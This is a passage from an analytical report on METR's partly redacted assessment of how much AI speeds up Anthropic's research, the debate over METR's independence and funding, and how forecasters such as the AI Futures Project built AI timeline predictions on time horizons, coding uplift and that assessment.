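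Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, publicly agreed with many of METR's conclusions. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details could show other companies how to go faster. METR did not endorse that defence, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

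Commercial secrecy is a plausible reason for removing passages, since a description of what speeds up Anthropic's research would be valuable to OpenAI. But removing them would also hide weak evidence, because a reader cannot tell whether a removed passage contained a decisive measurement or a few opinions.

### The case against METR's neutrality

Gyges thinks the arrangement cannot check Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands, and Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to. Anthropic pledged in a White House accord to work with independent evaluators, so having none would be awkward, but it could replace METR with another.

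Gyges wrote in September, before METR published the November assessment. Much of the argument responds to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with the supervisors that governments place in banks. Gyges is right on that narrower point, because bank supervisors have legal powers and METR has none, as METR had already made clear in its footnote about Sol.

The argument about money is weaker. In a September social media post, Bass (2026) asserted that METR was on Anthropic's "payroll", which contradicts METR's account of its funding. Bass's evidence is indirect, because it concerns more than $7 billion in Anthropic stock that Bass says belongs to Good Ventures, a foundation that supports many AI safety groups. Gyges makes a similar argument. Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, paid for a programme at the RAND Corporation that gave METR $10 million. Gyges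 suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

Even so, a rise in Anthropic's share price could make METR's potential funders richer, and a finding that Anthropic understates its risks could lower that price. Stan (2026) described this dependence for AI safety groups in general in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, though the article's example was Redwood Research, which has worked with METR. METR's ban on donations from AI company employees would not by itself exclude an investor. This is a conflict of interest, but a remote one, and it does not predict what METR would publish.

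The timing of the assessment raises a similar question, because METR published it on 5 November, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company planned the sale for later that month. Investors could easily read "twice as fast" as good news, particularly because Anthropic's business plan depends on AI improving AI. METR's finding, published under an outside group's name, could therefore serve as a launch claim for the whole company.

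Nobody has produced evidence that METR chose the date to help Anthropic. METR's team had finished work only a week earlier, and delaying a finding about risk until after the sale would have kept it from investors. But Anthropic was already preparing the sale when it decided which evidence to remove.

### The case for METR

METR has repeatedly published findings unfavorable to Anthropic. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research, and found Anthropic's evidence inadequate (METR, 2026). Anthropic's summary of its staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

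The November criticism was more serious because it concerned what Anthropic had told the public. In its public August report, Anthropic had written that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's private indicators, and wrote that the public report understated the speedup overall. Anthropic could have redacted the non-public figures behind this criticism but let METR print them.

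Such findings show that METR is willing to criticise Anthropic and that Anthropic tolerates some criticism. They are weaker evidence about what METR might have left out. However, METR published the 1.1 and 1.4 estimates along with the 1.9 and discounted the twelvefold speed-up in the staff polls, so it did not simply repeat the most dramatic numbers it heard.

Outsiders could not have obtained this evidence otherwise. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, an analyst could argue that Anthropic had made one jump with Claude Mythos and then returned to its old pace. Including the unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more likely. It raised the estimate only from about 1.7 to about 1.9, a small change compared with the uncertainty, but a permanently faster pace would lead to very different forecasts than a single jump. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted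 them in exchange for the report.

Six weeks before the assessment, Cotra (2026) had set a stricter standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Outsiders should be able to read the evidence and disagree. Cotra allowed for some redactions and thought that METR's August investigation of a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face had come fairly close to the standard. The November assessment fell well short of it, as METR conceded in its remark about relying on its judgement.

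METR's disclosures put it in a better position than Epoch AI was in 2024, when a contract with OpenAI kept OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath secret. Readers of the November assessment knew from the first paragraph who had controlled the evidence. They have good reason to believe the conclusions are METR's own, but much less basis for judging whether they are correct.

Gyges and Bass argue that people should not regard METR as independent, but neither measured whether forecasters, officials or the public trust it less than they used to. A survey could test this by showing people the same finding with and without the terms of METR's access.

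### Standards for evaluators

Anthropic has published criteria for independence. Evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. This would exclude evaluators with an obvious stake, but Anthropic chooses the evaluators and decides whether they meet the criteria. Free tokens and revocable access are forms of dependence, so a strict reading of the criteria might exclude METR.

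In July 2026 NAAIMES (2026), a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on measuring advanced AI, issued a best-practice document for third-party evaluators. A shared standard could help governments compare evaluators that now write their own rules, but it would not override a contract that lets a developer redact evidence.

Evaluators disagree about whether to accept fees from AI companies. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators, including Apollo, should receive fair compensation, as in more established industries. Fees could pay for much larger teams than METR's two and a half people, but they would also give an evaluator a financial reason to keep a company as a customer. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund for independent assessments.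 Evaluators would then depend less on any one company, but no less on the industry as a whole. Since METR already refuses fees, a fund would help it most by paying for tokens at market prices.

Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. The review could establish whether the people who assessed Anthropic had close personal ties there, which readers can't determine from a general disclosure about "some" staff.

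None of these measures would let anyone check the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let people Anthropic did not choose see the full assessment. A less drastic option is for a second evaluator to get the same data and make its own estimate before seeing METR's. Anthropic already works with two other evaluators, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. If a second team also arrived at a figure near two, readers would not have to rely on METR alone to believe it.

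## Forecasts built on the two measures

Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. The group had built much of its original forecast on METR's time horizons, which anyone can check against later measurements. Its new forecast relied more on METR's judgement of evidence that few outsiders have seen.

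### Time horizons in the AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025 the group published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group had mostly finished writing it before METR released its graph that March, so the scenario's dates did not come from the graph. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied the scenario, did use METR's data. It estimated when a leading company would develop a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company would also be able to run 30 copies per human research engineer on 5% of its computing power.

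One of their two methods extended METR's trend. It started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and assumed a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's seven months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months for 2024 onwards. Lifland and Jurkovic then had to decide how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need, which they could not determine from data. Jurkovic's central estimate was a month and a half of human work. Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years.

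They also gave a 40-45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *d* months, *n* doublings then take

$$T = d\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{n-1}) = 10d\,(1 - 0.9^n)$$

With *d* at 4.5, *T* stays below 45 months however large *n* is, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. The table shows the dates these assumptions give, starting from March 2025 and treating a working year as 2,000 hours. It leaves out the forecast's further adjustments for cost, speed and AI's help with research.

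| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

The forecast date for a ten-year time horizon shifts by three years depending on whether the doubling time stays constant or shortens, and METR had too few data points from 2024 and 2025 to determine which was right. Time horizons gave the forecast a starting point and a growth rate, but the forecasters had to choose the end point themselves.

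In April 2025 this method gave both forecasters a median of 2027. Lifland revised the method in May and got 2029. Both forecast later years once they considered factors outside their models, 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic. Jurkovic has since co-written several METR reports.

The assumed doubling time soon looked too short for 80% horizons. It implied a horizon of about 50 minutes by November 2025, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released that month, reached about 30 minutes. METR's older trend, a doubling every seven months, would have given 33.

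AI 2027 as a whole did somewhat better. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the scenario's quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. AI was speeding up AI software research much less than the scenario had predicted, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of the initial speed-up.

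### The AI Futures Project's newer methods

AI Futures Project kept time horizons in its next model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had, largely because the new forecast included less help from AI along the way. By April 2026 the group's forecasts were moving earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI system good enough at coding that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

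In August the group gave time horizons a smaller role. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explained that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. Forecasters also disagree strongly about whether doublings will keep getting shorter. The group now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If uplift is *u* today, an automated coder needs *U*, and the quantity *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, the wait is

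$$T = d \log_2 \frac{U - 1}{u - 1}$$

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 at the time, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. Reaching an automated coder would therefore take 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which gives a forecast of May 2028.

Forecasts based on uplift have a clearer end point than those based on time horizons, but their starting value is much harder to measure. Kokotajlo took the growth rate partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who probably overestimate how much AI helps them. A third method extrapolated AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found encouraging. However, the same people chose the parameters for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views.

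METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed the forecast far more than the new methods had. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) called it the forecasters' biggest single source of evidence. They calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. METR's main figures give the same result. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

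The group then used several methods to forecast when AI would become a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. All the forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
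| Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

None of the first five methods extrapolates time horizons. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because several depend on METR's assessment or on figures from Anthropic and its staff. If METR misjudged the evidence, several of the dates are wrong for the same reason. Anthropic removed most of that evidence from the public version, so other forecasters cannot recalculate the 1.7 figure as they can refit METR's curve.

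Tom Davidson, who designed the simple model of AI improving its own software, also shortened his forecast. But in *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) was more cautious about what would follow, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold back research after AI automates it.

### Forecasts of the scores themselves

Forecasts of horizons and test scores are easier to grade than forecasts of automated researchers. In April 2025 Thomas Kwa of METR guessed that horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks that developers can train on with reinforcement learning. He expected horizons on more realistic work to stay on the seven-month trend. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues measured a doubling time of about 3.6 months on checkable tasks, which is within the range Kwa guessed for well-defined tasks.

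A simple calculation supports it. The best time horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and the latest measurement came 20 months later.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 20 months | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.9 | About 7 hours |
| 4 months | 5 | 32 hours |
| 4.2 months | 4.8 | 27 hours, METR's highest figure |

METR's headline trend in 2025, a doubling every seven months, was too slow. The faster trend since 2024, which then rested on only a few models, was nearly right. METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, but the seven-month trend was probably too slow even allowing for that. If the new tasks make horizons look twice as long as the old ones would, the doubling time is still only 5.3 months. The new horizon measurement would have to be almost four times too high to fit seven months.

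A forecaster cannot tell from the calculation why horizons grew so fast. Suppose that AI's general ability would have lengthened the best horizon to 7 hours, and that extra practice on checkable software tasks multiplied it by almost four, to 27 hours. The best horizon would also be 27 hours if models had become that much better at every kind of work and no developer had targeted software. A forecaster can distinguish the two explanations only by looking at work that developers have not trained for.

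Changing the tasks also makes it hard to judge forecasts. In January, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March had abandoned that figure as much too low. The original forecast looks very accurate against METR's figure of 27 hours. But the best models of November might well have scored far above 24 hours on the old tasks, so both the forecast and the change of mind are defensible.

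The journalist Timothy B. Lee projected in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (April 2026) that models would complete 40-hour tasks in 2027 and 160-hour tasks in 2028 if horizons kept doubling every six or seven months. At METR's November doubling rate, the best models would pass 40 hours in January 2027 and 160 hours in August 2027. Testing these forecasts will be expensive, because timing a 160-hour task once costs at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of pay.

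FrontierMath scores are harder to extrapolate than time horizons because a percentage cannot keep doubling. Forecasters usually fit an S-shaped curve, and they need to know the maximum score because the curve is steepest halfway to it. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted one to RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and found that a modest change in the assumed maximum moved the predicted date of saturation by about half a year.

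Faulty problems in the original Tier 4 limited the maximum score to about 60%. GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 38% was already past the halfway point, where growth on an S-shaped curve begins to slow. A forecaster who assumed a maximum of 100% would have expected growth to keep speeding up. Faulty problems also made Epoch AI's own projection for Tiers 1-3 hard to grade.

### A burst of reinforcement learning

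One explanation for the faster trend is that developers began using much more compute for reinforcement learning around 2024. On this account, the benefit will fade. For example, a hypothetical developer uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning, and its total compute grows fourfold each year. It can increase reinforcement learning compute fortyfold in the first year, which raises the share to 10%. It cannot repeat that increase the next year, because the share would reach 100% and leave nothing for the rest of training. From then on, reinforcement learning compute can grow little faster than total compute.

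The explanation implies that the past trend contains a one-off gain. A horizon that doubles every 3.5 months grows about 116-fold in two years, compared with about 11-fold if it doubles every seven months. Models would keep that extra, roughly tenfold gain after growth slowed, but a forecaster who extended the faster trend would expect them to repeat it every two years.

The timing fits, and so does the concentration of gains in programming and mathematics. Davidson also attributes part of the recent acceleration to reinforcement learning. But the predicted slowdown has not appeared. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time for 2025 at roughly 3.5 months, almost the same as METR's figure for November 2026.

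If growth slows, the difference will soon be visible. From 27 hours in November 2026, the best horizon would grow to about 270 hours within a year at METR's current rate, or to about 90 hours if the seven-month trend returned. A slowdown would not prove the explanation, because a chip shortage could also cause one.

### What one more doubling means

A forecast based on doublings treats every doubling as the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in their October 2026 study. METR's formula makes difficulty rise in a straight line with the logarithm of task length. They replaced the line with a flexible curve *f*, the same for every AI model:

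$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here *α* is the model's ability, *β* is the steepness and *t* is the length of the task. To see which version predicted better, they fitted each to four-fifths of the task families and tested it on the rest. The flexible curve beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy, although the margin was uncertain for some. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grew from 4 minutes to 15 had therefore improved only slightly at tasks of any length, although METR's graph shows almost two doublings.

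This weakens the historical trend less than one might expect. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's ability, *α*, directly and adjusted the scale, the graph was almost identical to METR's. METR's straight line averages over the whole suite, so its estimates follow a model's general performance on the tasks even where the stated number of hours is doubtful.

Forecasts are more exposed to error because they extend the curve to task lengths where nobody has measured its shape. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the line to stay straight for tasks longer than 30 hours. If it flattens there, a small improvement could take a model from 40-hour tasks to 160-hour ones within weeks, while a steeper curve could stall horizons even as models improve as fast as ever.

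### Could the graph set the pace?

Writers often compare METR's graph to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, said in 2000 that the law had become "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy". Companies knew they would fall behind if they moved more slowly than the curve, so they invested enough to keep up.

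METR's graph could work in the same way. Investors see that horizons double every few months and expect the next model to continue the line. A developer whose model fell below the line would look weak, so it would spend more on long programming tasks, and its next model would score closer to the line. This could happen without the developer having METR's tasks or setting a target for its METR score. By November 2025, investors' expectations were strong enough that an OpenAI employee who posts as roon called the graph a "load bearing institution" for the world's stock markets.

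Most of the growth in time horizons came before METR published its graph, when nobody could have been targeting the measure. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour when the graph came out. That is nearly eleven doublings, compared with fewer than five since. The acceleration of 2024 also came before the graph.

Another problem for the argument is that developers exceeded the trend. METR reported in 2025 that time horizons were doubling every seven months, and a developer aiming for that trend would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026. Developers may have treated the trend as a minimum, but then it would explain little about their actual pace.

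Expectations affect how much money developers can raise for computing power. This makes it less convincing to reply, as others do, that progress depends on computing power and technical discoveries, which expectations cannot produce. The graph could also help end the trend it shows, if campaigns for a slowdown succeed. Nguyen and Fithian note that it has helped people campaign for one, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

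The graph may have helped to sustain the trend since 2025, though it probably did not create it. Showing that it did help would take evidence about developers' decisions, such as one raising a budget because its model was below the trend line.

A self-fulfilling forecast can be accurate and still mislead. For example, an influential forecast of 30-hour horizons within a year might lead developers to move money from medical research tools to programming. The best model might then reach 30 hours, when without the forecast it would have reached 15 and the medical tools would have been better. The forecast would be scored as fully accurate. But that record would mislead a government trying to estimate how fast AI would advance with less investment, because the forecast helped cause the investment. It would also make progress look inevitable when it depended partly on what people believed.

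### Evidence from other kinds of work

If training towards the measure has damaged the forecasting signal, time horizons should pull steadily further ahead of performance on work that developers have targeted less. A constant gap would be much less serious. If METR's horizons are always *R* times as long as horizons on real work, and they double every *d* months, real work reaches any given horizon later by

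$$\text{delay} = d \log_2 R$$

Naam found a ratio of 33 at 80% success for OpenAI's internal research work. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, that ratio amounts to a delay of about a year and a half. As long as the ratio stayed constant, a forecaster could add that delay to a predicted date. If the ratio grew, the delay would get longer each year, and the forecaster could no longer work out from past scores how much to add.

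There are reasons to expect a growing gap. The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025) argues that a problem suits a benchmark only if someone already knows what a solution looks like, and that developers can train models on such problems. For important discoveries, often no one knows in advance what a solution looks like. The essay compares forecasting transformative AI from METR's tasks to forecasting the Moon landing from prehistoric canoeing records. Critics replied that a trend can be useful without a theory behind it, and that METR had found similar growth on its messier tasks. That reply supports forecasts about programming more than forecasts about scientific discovery, because even METR's messier tasks had known solutions.

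The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence against a widening gap. It gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Even 21% is about eight times the best score from about a year earlier, so progress was also rapid outside METR's kind of task.

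But the index is losing its value as an outside check. Anthropic used the score as a launch claim, and other developers now have a reason to train their models on freelance projects. Fable 5.2's large lead over Astra could come from a more capable model or from more practice at this kind of work, and the score alone cannot show which. Scores from two dates are also too few to establish a growth rate that forecasters could compare with METR's.

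Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match either increase.

Those numbers do not show that models are worse at coding than their horizons suggest. Suppose that coding is a share *c* of the work behind a release, that it becomes 2.8 times as fast, and that the rest takes as long as before. Releases become 1.3 times as frequent if

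$$(1 - c) + \frac{c}{2.8} = \frac{1}{1.3}$$

which gives a *c* of about 36%. Good coding models would produce both results if programmers spend nearly two-thirds of their effort on other things, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works. The study is a warning against using time horizons to forecast economic effects, even when the horizons themselves are accurate.

Naam's data come closest to the pattern of a degraded signal. OpenAI's horizon on its internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied, so the ratio was rising. But four months is a short period, and the rise could reflect a faulty conversion from ECI scores to horizons. Kwa had also expected from the start that horizons would grow more slowly on realistic work.

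The pattern therefore appears in research work but not in freelance projects. Time horizons still show fairly well how fast models improve at checkable software tasks, and the early 2025 forecasts that used the faster trend came close. But time horizons are a poor guide to when AI will take over research, and the AI Futures Project had reduced their role in forecasting this before METR published its November results. FrontierMath's Tier 4 is saturated, so its scores can no longer help forecast the next model's performance.
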